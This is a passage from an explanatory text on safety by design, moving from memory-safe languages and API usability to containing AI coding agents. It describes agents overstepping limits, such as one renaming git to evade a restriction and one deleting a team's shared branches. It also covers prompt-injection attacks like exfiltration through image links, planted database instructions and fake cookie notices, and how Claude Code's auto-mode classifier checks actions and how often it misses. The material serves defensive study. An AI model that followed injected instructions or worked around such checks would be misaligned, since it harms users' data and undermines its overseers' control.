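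The mark is useful only if somebody looks at it. Kern recommends an automatic check that rejects risky operations outside modules on a central list, and an expert who reviews each module before adding it. The expert has to read the whole module, because an `unsafe` block may rely on a length that another function in the same module can change. When the check rejects some code, its error message should name the safe alternative. Kern argues that this teaches programmers better than a training course, because they get the advice when they need it and can't forget it.

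These measures deliberately slow down anyone who writes risky code, so they work only if programmers almost never have to write it. Otherwise, as Arnold warned, programmers will write shortcuts. The organisation therefore has to supply safe versions of nearly everything its programmers need, which takes a lot of expert work at the start.

### Android's figures for Rust

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of an array, made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year, according to Kern, and 24% by 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The team achieved most of this reduction without rewriting its old C and C++ code, which was still the bulk of the system in 2024.

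Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with the older languages:

| Measure | Rust | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | About 0.2 | About 1,000 |
| Withdrawn changes, among medium and large ones | About a quarter of the C++ rate | – |
| Time in code review | About 25% less than C++ | – |
| Revisions per change of similar size | About 20% fewer than C++ | – |

The first row is the most striking, but it rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust. If flaws occur independently, a count of one is compatible with a true average of 0.025 to 5.6 (the 95% Poisson interval), or about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++, so chance can't explain much of the difference.

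The age of the code is a more serious problem. Vander Stoep describes the figure for C and C++ as historical, and doesn't say how old the code is. Researchers and attackers have had many years to find flaws in Android's C++, but much less time with its Rust. If they have found only one in twenty of the flaws in the Rust code, the true density would be 4 per million lines, still 250 times lower than the figure for C and C++. For the advantage to shrink to a factor of ten, the Rust code would have to contain 500 flaws, 499 of them unnoticed. I therefore wouldn't rely on "1,000 times", but it is hard to believe that the advantage is small.

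The figures also help address a common worry about `unsafe` blocks, which contain about 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines. If those lines were as prone to flaws as C, they should contain about 200 flaws, but the team has found one. Vander Stoep suggests that the checks that remain on inside the blocks, the modules' small size and extra attention from reviewers all help, but isn't sure how much each contributes.

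The evidence on speed is weaker. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, and many of the programmers worked in both languages, but nobody assigned the work at random, and teams may have chosen Rust for projects that suited it. The measures also leave out the time programmers spent learning Rust. Even so, the results suggest that a safer language need not slow a team down. The Rust programmers had to withdraw faulty changes much less often, and each withdrawal can interrupt several other teams.

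### How the memory allocator stopped the one flaw

The one flaw was a linear buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. In a linear buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory, one byte after another, into whatever comes next. An attacker who controls those bytes can sometimes take over the program. Android's engineers found the flaw before any public release included it, and they concluded that it wouldn't have been exploitable anyway on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator.

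Scudo is an allocator, the part of a system that hands out memory to programs. It surrounds large pieces of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch. A linear overflow hits a guard page before it can reach anything valuable, and the program crashes at the first byte it touches there. This protection doesn't depend on knowing about image formats or the mistake in CrabbyAVIF. A memory error that jumps straight to a distant address could still miss the guard page.

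The crash also helped the engineers find the flaw, but their crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the investigation. They have since fixed the reports. Scudo is on by default, but Android phone makers don't have to use it, so some devices may lack it. Google is working with the phone makers to make it mandatory.

### Bounds checks for code that is already in C++

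Few organisations can rewrite all their old code in Rust. Google has instead added bounds checks to the standard library that its C++ programs already use, so programmers don't have to change the code that calls it. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the checks slowed its services by 0.30% on average. Compilers can safely remove many of the checks, such as those in a loop that clearly stays within the array. Engineers also removed one unnecessary check that had caused about a seventh of the original slowdown.

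The bounds checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and Google expects them to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new ones a year. They also disrupted an exercise in which Google's security staff were attacking its systems. The rate of segmentation faults, crashes caused by forbidden memory access, fell by 30%, which Google attributes to the bugs it fixed. Part of the fall might only reflect how crashes are counted, though, because a failed bounds check also stops a program but may not count as a segmentation fault.

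Google's engineers turned on the checks in stages. They began with tests, where they found hundreds of bugs, and then gave programmers time to adapt before the checks reached live services. The last stage started with a few services and took several months. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes this work, which included collaboration with Apple. Google still lets a few parts of its code skip the checks for speed, after a review. The checks increased computing use by 0.30%, which is a substantial amount at Google's scale.

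Hoare's customers made the same choice in the 1960s on far slower machines, and the C++ standard now supports it. *C++26* (Dargo, 2026) explains that all three major versions of the C++ standard library already had optional checks, but each worked differently. The 2026 standard gives them a single definition. According to Sutter, who chaired the C++ standards committee for many years, the checks cover dozens of the most common operations. They don't make C++ as safe as Rust, because a program can still use a raw memory address without any check or use memory after freeing it.

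### Google's record against injection

Kern's evidence for the typed commands and self-cleaning web pages is also from Google. Hundreds of its web applications use page-building libraries of this kind, and in recent years people have reported fewer than one XSS flaw a year across all of them. Google Photos, which used the libraries from the start, has never had one reported. In the hundreds of applications that use the protected database functions, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in more than a decade. A small team of security experts maintains all this for thousands of programmers.

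These figures count only reported flaws and come from the company that built the protection, and Kern gives no matching figures for similar applications without it. But many attackers and researchers examine Google's applications, so a flaw that nobody reports for ten years is probably rare. A smaller company might not do as well, because Google can enforce the rules automatically on all its code and can afford the experts.

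A programmer could also bypass the types by looking up each character of a visitor's text in a table of trusted single-character strings and joining the results into a "trusted" command. This would compile, and the command would be as dangerous as one built directly from the visitor's text. Kern says this hasn't been a significant problem at Google because the code would look so obviously wrong. The method is meant to prevent honest mistakes, and Kern doesn't recommend relying on it where the author of the code may be an attacker.

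### Certificate checks in shipped software

When an application connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate to prove its identity. The application has to check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the name on it is the bank's. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues audited how well software other than web browsers did this. They redirected each program to a fake server that presented three certificates in turn:

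- one that the researchers had signed themselves, with the right name
- one that they had signed themselves, with a wrong name
- one from a genuine authority, but for an unrelated site called AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us

A sound program rejects all three. Many important programs accepted at least one, including Chase's mobile banking application and the payment kits that Amazon and PayPal gave to online shops. The researchers then read or reverse-engineered the code to find out why.

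In Amazon's case, the cause was one word. The programmer had used cURL, a popular library for fetching data, and wanted to turn on the check of the server's name:

```
curl_setopt($handle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

The setting looks as if it takes true or false, but it took a number. The default, 2, required the name in the certificate to match the server's. A value of 1 required only that the certificate contain some name. PHP, the language the kit was written in, converts `true` to 1, so the programmer disabled the check while trying to turn it on. The shop would have been safe if the programmer had left the line out. PayPal made the same mistake in April 2012 while repairing an earlier version that had disabled all the checks.

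Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". cURL's maintainer, Stenberg (2012), replied on the project's mailing list that the remark seemed to be only about this one setting with three values. But the project changed the setting within weeks. From the next release, a value of 1 produced an error and left the default in place, so even a program that ignored the error kept the full check. Since 2019, cURL has treated 1 the same as 2.

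Python's standard tools for fetching web pages originally didn't check certificates at all. Programmers used them in high-security applications despite a warning in a bright pink box at the top of the manual. Python's developers turned the checks on by default in late 2014, which protected people who had never read the warning.

The audit shows how misleading interfaces led to real flaws, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose which programs to test. An experiment is needed to show that a better interface would have prevented the flaws, since the programmers who used cURL might have been less careful than others.

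### An experiment with 256 programmers

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with five Python encryption libraries, reported in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They emailed about 52,000 Python programmers whose addresses they had found on GitHub, and 256 completed the study with usable answers. Each worked in a web browser with one of the libraries, assigned at random. Some had to create and store a key and then encrypt a message with it. Others had similar tasks with a more complicated kind of encryption, and also had to check a certificate. The instructions asked them to imagine users in dangerous places whose devices might be confiscated, so everyone had a reason to care about security.

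Three of the libraries (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl) were promoted as easy to use. The other two, PyCrypto and M2Crypto, left more choices to the programmer. Among solutions that worked, the odds of being secure were 11 to 25 times higher with each of the first three libraries than with PyCrypto. The programmers' experience with Python made no detectable difference.

Eleven people who used PyCrypto chose DES, an obsolete encryption method. PyCrypto's manual advised against DES, but nine of the eleven had found insecure examples on blogs or on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Users of PyNaCl and Keyczar did not have to choose an encryption method.

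Simplicity did not solve every problem, however. Keyczar had the best security results but the worst manual, and it had no documented way to create a key from within a program. One participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." On the harder set of tasks, only 14% of Keyczar solutions worked. A programmer who gives up on a secure library may well switch to an insecure one.

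The simple libraries also didn't cover everything the programmers had to do. With cryptography.io, every working solution to the basic encryption task was secure, but only 30% of the working solutions for creating and storing a key were. Many participants saved the key unencrypted, so anyone who took the device could read it. Only 22.4% of the solutions to the certificate-checking task worked, and none was secure.

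About 20% of the working solutions were insecure even though the programmers who wrote them believed they were secure. Those programmers would have had no reason to ask for help.

### A partial replication

In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment with freelancers and students, paying them $35 each. Thirty-five people wrote code for the basic tasks, using the 2017 study's versions of either PyCrypto or cryptography.io. Among working solutions, 43% were secure with PyCrypto and 70% with cryptography.io (odds ratio 4.7, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 19.4). The effect was in the same direction as in the first study, but smaller.

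Both studies judged security only among solutions that worked. A library's user also cares about how often it produces code that is both working and secure, which I have calculated from the published figures for the basic tasks:

| Study and library | Worked | Secure, if it worked | Worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues, PyCrypto | 85% | 15% | 13% |
| Acar and colleagues, Keyczar | 40% | 75% | 30% |
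| Acar and colleagues, cryptography.io | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Fulton and colleagues, PyCrypto | 83% | 43% | 36% |
| Fulton and colleagues, cryptography.io | 59% | 70% | 41% |

By this measure, the advantage of cryptography.io almost disappears in the second study, because fewer of its users got their code to work. With only 35 people, that could easily be chance. The old versions may also have caused trouble, since the advice participants found online often described newer ones. Still, the replication did not confirm the full benefit. The first study has its own bias, because people assigned to the hardest libraries dropped out more often, and those who stayed may have been unusually able.

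Fulton and colleagues also gave other participants finished code that contained vulnerabilities. One group had to read the code and point them out, and another had to fix them. The choice of library made no clear difference to security in these tasks. People who could only read the code identified 75 of 185 vulnerabilities, while those who could run and fix it identified 24 of 200. Everyone in the second group began by running the code, and 31 of the 40 moved on as soon as it ran successfully.

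So a good interface helps people who write code but may do little for those who check it. More programmers now spend their time checking code written by language models. If they behave like Fulton's participants, the interface has to prevent mistakes while the model is writing, because the programmer may not catch them later.

### When a language model is the caller

Models make some mistakes with tools that an interface can rule out. In a guide published in December 2024, *Building Effective Agents*, Anthropic described one from its work on a coding agent. The agent's tools accepted relative file paths, whose meaning depends on the folder the agent is working in:

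```
edit("settings.txt")                     # depends on the current folder
edit("/home/ana/shop/settings.txt")      # always the same file
```

The model made mistakes with relative paths after moving to another folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require the full path and reported that the model then used it flawlessly, though it gave no counts. The model could still name the wrong file, but which file a path referred to no longer depended on the model's current folder.

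*SWE-agent* (2024), a study by researchers at Princeton, measured a similar change. Whenever the model edited a file, a checker looked for new syntax errors. If it found one, it discarded the edit and showed the model the error. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of 300 real software problems with the checker and 15% without it. Some of that nine-problem difference may have been luck.

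These results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2025 the same group released mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler agent that worked only through an ordinary command line, with no special editor or checker. With a newer model, it solved about 65% of a similar set of 500 problems. Because the models and problems had changed, comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, but it does show that a capable model no longer needed the old interface to do useful work.

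*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues for redesigning software for machine callers. It treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a temporary way for models to use programs designed for people. Whether such a redesign is worthwhile probably depends on its purpose. Features that help a weak model finish its work become less useful as models improve, but restrictions that protect someone else's data remain useful for as long as the model sometimes gets things wrong.

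Kern's techniques should suit models fairly well. A model can read an error message that names the safe alternative and correct its code at once, without having been taught the rule beforehand. But Kern relies on programmers' reluctance to write code that looks obviously wrong, and a model trying hard to make a program compile may not share it. Like the agent that renamed git to get around a restriction, a coding model might wrap a rejected line in an `unsafe` block, or delete the setting that forbids such blocks. The list of permitted modules should therefore be kept where the model can't edit it, and a person should approve additions to it.

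The same ideas apply to the deleted branches. The agent's maker could have given it a tool that takes one exact name and has no option for the server:

```
delete_local_branch("old-login-page")
```

This tool can't affect the team's shared copy, whatever name the model supplies. That protects the branches only if the agent has no other way to reach them, such as a command line with stored credentials.

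## Limiting what a language model's output can do

Most coding agents have a command line, which lets them do anything their machine and credentials allow. Containment therefore has to cover every way the model's text can affect the world. Containment is the most direct way to meet a requirement that must hold for every output.

The usual starting point is least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Agents make this harder, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), because people value their flexibility. That tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start.

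A designer can withhold a power completely, grant it within limits, make its effects reversible, or confine the agent to a sandbox. These options are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, and most tools need more than one.

### Withholding a power

Removing a tool rules out every harm that needs it, as with the calendar agent's email tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority. It proposes revealing a risky tool only when the task reaches a step that needs it and somebody has authorised its use.

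It is hard to find every way a language model's output can cause a given effect. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes an assistant that can read email but can't contact websites. An attacker's message tells it to show the user a picture whose web address contains the text of a private email. When the user's device fetches the picture, it sends that text to the attacker's server. Willison therefore wants assistants to display images and links only if they point to approved sites. Even then, the assistant could persuade the user to paste a block of scrambled text containing private data into a website.

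Designers can also withhold information from the model. The calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment had read the appointment's title. Doshi et al. suggest hiding unrelated event details before the model writes an email, so that it cannot reveal a diagnosis.

Withholding a power also removes the work that needed it. An agent without email can't answer any.

### Granting a power for one folder, host or task

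When the agent does need a power, the designer can narrow it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five places to do so, which the shop's refund agent can illustrate:

| What the designer limits | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The tools it can see | Order lookup and refunds, but not price changes |
| When it may use a tool | Refunds only after it has found an order |
| The values it may supply | At most £100, to the customer who placed that order |
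| The data a tool returns | The last four digits of a card, not the whole number |
| What a helper agent inherits | A helper that drafts the apology can't issue refunds |

Permissions can also be short-lived. Zhang and colleagues propose a long-lived agent that keeps the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. For each task, it starts a temporary agent with only the data the task needs. An injected instruction in a flight-search result might still mislead the temporary agent, but the instruction's influence ends with the task.

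An agent shouldn't decide which permissions its task needs, because a hijacked agent could ask for more. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gives this decision to a separate classifier, which predicts the permissions from the task description. Nothing the agent reads later can change them. But a vague description such as "clean up old branches" gives the classifier little information about which permissions are needed.

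Narrow permissions don't prevent mistakes in the actions they allow. An agent that can write to only one folder can still ruin the files in it, and the refund agent can still pay the wrong Maria Lopez.

### Making the action reversible

A designer who can't prevent a mistake may be able to make it reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as looking something up, from reversible and irreversible ones. An action's category depends mostly on the tools, so a designer can sort the actions before the agent starts.

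Many irreversible actions have a reversible version. The agent can save an email as a draft, or the mail server can hold it for ten minutes before sending it. A delete command can move files to a bin that empties after 30 days. Ordinary code can copy a database before the agent changes it. The copy has to be protected by credentials that the agent doesn't have and can't find, or one mistaken command could destroy both the database and the copy.

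Undoing a series of steps is harder. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the work fails. If it had booked a flight and then a hotel, it might cancel the hotel first. But a language model writes the recovery logic, so that logic can fail in ways nobody has listed. Restoring a saved copy with ordinary code is safer where it's possible. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's files and working context together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt, which should make the agent less likely to repeat it.

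Rollback mechanisms are still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment. Coding is an easier case because programmers already keep old versions of their files. Anthropic lets Claude Code's auto mode edit files inside a project without a check by its classifier, partly because the user can review those edits through version control.

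Making actions reversible does not prevent or undo leaks. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough state before every destructive action to restore what was there, but notes that sent emails and calls to other companies' services may be impossible to reverse.

### Running the agent in a sandbox

Coding agents write and run their own programs, so limits on a fixed set of tools may not cover what those programs do. A sandbox makes the operating system enforce the limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers each command and any program the command starts. These can change files only in the current working folder and reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks where each connection goes.

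The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* warns that a hijacked agent without the network limit could send out the user's private login keys, and one without the file limit could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Stronger isolation is available, up to a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

Inside the sandbox, the agent can still destroy whatever the user has put there. It can also leak data over a permitted connection. For example, it could read a confidential contract in the project folder and send the text to the company that hosts its language model. The user wanted to forbid this combination of steps, but the sandbox has to allow each one because the agent can't work without reading files and contacting its model.

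### Separating the model that reads from the part that acts

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, targets prompt injection by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

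1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. It then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show the user `$VAR2`.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach it. The controller may pass back an answer that it can check completely, such as one choice from a fixed set of categories. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and fails if a single path lets untrusted text through.

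It also leaves a gap. An attacker who can't change which actions the agent takes may still change the data those actions use. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), was built to close it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design with a plan much like this one:

```
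messages = read_channel("general")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole program before any messages are read. A planted message therefore can't add a step to the program, but it could still give a false address for Bob. To guard against this, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Here, the policy could refuse to send anything to an address that came from the channel.

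That policy would also refuse when the address really is Bob's, and such refusals are one of CaMeL's drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on the policies halved the share of simulated banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

The separation itself makes agents fail more often, even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which teams of agents, using five different models, were given 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In most of the failures, the agent had committed to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent that discovers an unexpected problem can't add a step, as an ordinary agent could, because it can follow only the branches already in its program.

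*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a less favourable result for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own defence completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to run it and were comparing it with their own system, so the reported gap may be somewhat too large.

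Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because the planner can't predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for many possible screens. Their design kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance.

### What still gets through CaMeL

An attacker can sometimes choose which of the planner's branches the agent follows. A plan for browsing the web will probably include a step that closes any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site, taking only actions that were in the plan.

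*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags don't protect every plan if they follow data but not the choices a program makes. CaMeL has a strict mode that tags those choices too, but Garby and colleagues found that it changes a variable's tag only on the branch the program takes. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public tag. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable, which reveals that the customer is rich.

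Dividing work among several agents gives attackers another opening. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. All three agents ran CaMeL, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the planted text as a request from its user and sent the email. The researchers fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions. Averaged over five models, attacks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with it, and never with the fix.

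GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of those attacks without CaMeL. The researchers warn against concluding much from this, because stronger attacks might work. But a team that added CaMeL to such a model would give up some usefulness for protection whose benefit this benchmark can't show.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

CaMeL tracks data while a program runs. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), checks the program before it runs. The agent writes its actions as code in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track capabilities. A capability is a token that grants one specific power, such as writing to one folder. Code can't use a power without its token, and each function's type records which tokens the function holds.

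Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents only with a pure function, meaning one that holds no capabilities and so can't write a file, contact a server or have any other side effect:

```
val report = readClassified("secret/incident.txt")

report.map(text => text.take(200))                // accepted
report.map(text => { out.write(text); text })     // rejected
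```

The accepted line takes the first 200 characters, and the result stays in a wrapper. The compiler rejects the other line because it uses `out`, a capability to write to an ordinary file. The compiler also prevents the agent from keeping a capability for later. If the agent gets access to a folder for one block of code, it can't carry that access out of the block. TACIT also forbids the language features that could hide a capability from the compiler, and the agent can't turn them back on.

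People can still use the secrets. The system can send a wrapped report to a trusted model on the user's own machine, and that model returns a wrapped summary. When the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the cloud-hosted model running the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary requests with 10 prompt injections, which made 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user openly asked for secrets or pretended to be someone entitled to them, such as a system administrator in an emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials with the wrapper and again without it. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

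| Model and trials | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5, the 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

Without the wrapper, security depended on the model. Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in eleven. Newer models might leak fewer, but the wrapper's protection is meant to work whichever model is used.

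Alone, 131 trials without a leak would show only that the leak rate is probably below about 2.3%, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the trials reuse the same ten injections. The compiler's check is stronger evidence because it applies to every program the agent could write. The trials mainly help to show that the check's implementation has no obvious hole. They also started with the secrets in a marked folder. In a real project, a password may be in an ordinary settings file, and the wrapper protects it only if somebody has marked that file.

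The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful in these trials. Sonnet answered 99.2% of the ordinary requests correctly with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax scored 90.0% and 88.3%. Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artefact, since Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Writing in Scala also seems to do little harm to performance. On simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they used ordinary tool calls. The researchers credit clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. At most 8% of the code snippets in these tests needed a retry after an error. On 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five problems.

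The comparison with CaMeL is less clear. On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks, and in that one the agent had only quoted a hotel review that recommended a rival hotel. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, while CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks, while CaMeL completed 1.4%. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, but it's hard to say which is more useful because the gaps are so large in both directions.

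Odersky and colleagues state three limits of TACIT. It doesn't prevent wrong answers, so an agent may summarise the report badly without leaking it. An agent could also reveal a secret through timing, for instance by taking longer when an employee's salary is above a certain figure. And once the agent starts an external program, the compiler can't check what that program does. They recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox around the whole system.

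### Does containment make agents useless?

People want agents because agents can handle work that nobody planned in detail, and every limit rules out some of that work. This objection to limits is strongest for tasks whose steps come from someone else's text. A user who says "do whatever the client asks in this email" wants the email to control the agent, which CaMeL prevents.

Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic calls them "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A project that starts using a new package server may stop working until someone approves the address. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox on Linux also depends on two extra programs that the user may have to install.

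But the effect on task performance differs greatly between designs. TACIT's ranged from a small loss to a small gain, while CaMeL's losses ranged from 13 points for strong models to half the tasks or more. A designer can therefore reserve the kind of separation that sacrifices more performance for agents that both read strangers' text and can do serious harm. That might include an agent that pays invoices, but probably not one that summarises news articles and has no other tools.

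A sandbox can also make an agent more useful, since the agent no longer has to ask before each harmless command. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a blog post by the consultancy Develeap, reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. If an agent would otherwise ask 50 times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, that saves the user seven minutes a day. The sandbox saves time overall if its upkeep takes less than that.

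The client's email is a harder case. Letting strangers direct the agent also lets attackers direct it, and no design can remove that danger without removing the feature. The designer can still limit what a stranger's request can trigger, for example by letting the agent draft a reply or propose a meeting but not send money.

### Containing the branch-deleting agent

For the agent that deleted its team's branches, the means fit together as follows.

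The agent works on a copy of the repository inside a sandbox that contains no stored credentials. It can delete local branches freely, and it finds nothing useful if it searches for other tokens. It can reach the shared server only through a proxy, which holds the real credential outside the sandbox. Claude Code's web version has a similar arrangement. InfoQ (2025) reports that its proxy checks each git operation, for instance to ensure that the agent pushes only to the branch set for that session. Because git treats deleting a shared branch as a kind of push, such a proxy should refuse to delete any other branch, however the agent writes the command.

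A user who does want a tidy server can turn on one more tool for that task:

```
archive_shared_branch("old-login-page")
```

Code outside the sandbox carries out this request. It moves the branch to an archive that the agent can't change, and the server deletes the branch after 30 days. The user gets a shorter list of branches. If the agent has misjudged one, a colleague can restore it.

The session's own branch still needs the server's 30-day store of old versions, since the proxy lets the agent push to it.

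These limits would have saved the branches, whatever the agent's reason for deleting them. But the agent still has to write code on its own branch, and it may read bug reports from strangers while doing so. If one of those reports leads it to add a security flaw, the proxy will still accept the push.

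## Filtering what the model reads and does

Access limits will not stop the agent from pushing a security flaw to its own branch, because the credential, the command and the destination are all permitted.

The same action can also be right for one user and wrong for another. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request, a set of changes proposed for the shared code), and the agent tidies the branch and force-pushes the result over the old version. The user may have wanted that, or may have meant only the PR's description. If a colleague has added work to the branch in the meantime, the force-push erases it. A guardrail can help because, unlike a credential, it can compare the action with the request.

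### Checks of form and checks of meaning

A check of form tests whether an action fits a fixed pattern. For example, ordinary code can reject a refund above £100, or a message that doesn't match its schema (a list of the fields it must have and the type of value each may hold). These checks are fast, give the same result for the same input, and are easy for a reviewer to read. But they can't catch a wrong action that fits the pattern, such as a refund to the wrong customer named Maria Lopez.

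A check of meaning uses a model to judge whether the action is what the user wanted. For example, the model can judge whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push. But because the checker is also a language model, it can be wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested text patterns and language models on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a good check should block. A set of 174 patterns missed 13.4% of those 560, and two of the language models missed 10.5% each. But the people who wrote the patterns had already added rules after seeing many of these cases. On dangerous actions from areas the rules didn't target, such as cloud logins and databases, the patterns missed 52.9%.

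### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a model's judgment. Anthropic describes the version it released in March 2026, which works as follows:

1. A probe scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as files, web pages and the output of commands. If some text looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules settle the easy cases. Reading and searching files need no further check, and neither do edits inside the project folder.
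3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the classifier flags the action, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Its second answer decides.
5. If the answer is to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.
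6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

Reasoning takes time and money, so auto mode uses it only on actions that the first stage flags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally ran both stages, but Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might write that "this target is definitely agent-owned", and reading this could sway the classifier. The classifier also doesn't receive the text that tools return, so instructions planted in that text don't reach it. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier can block the attempt without having read the page, because the user never asked the agent to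 send the passwords.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and tool results. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't see the tool results, it can't determine whether an agent cancelling "job abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts from a more reliable source. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

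Delegation creates a similar problem. An agent can hand part of its job to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from its user. Everything the second agent does may then look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back.

### What the error rates mean

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and a false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic published both for auto mode:

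| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

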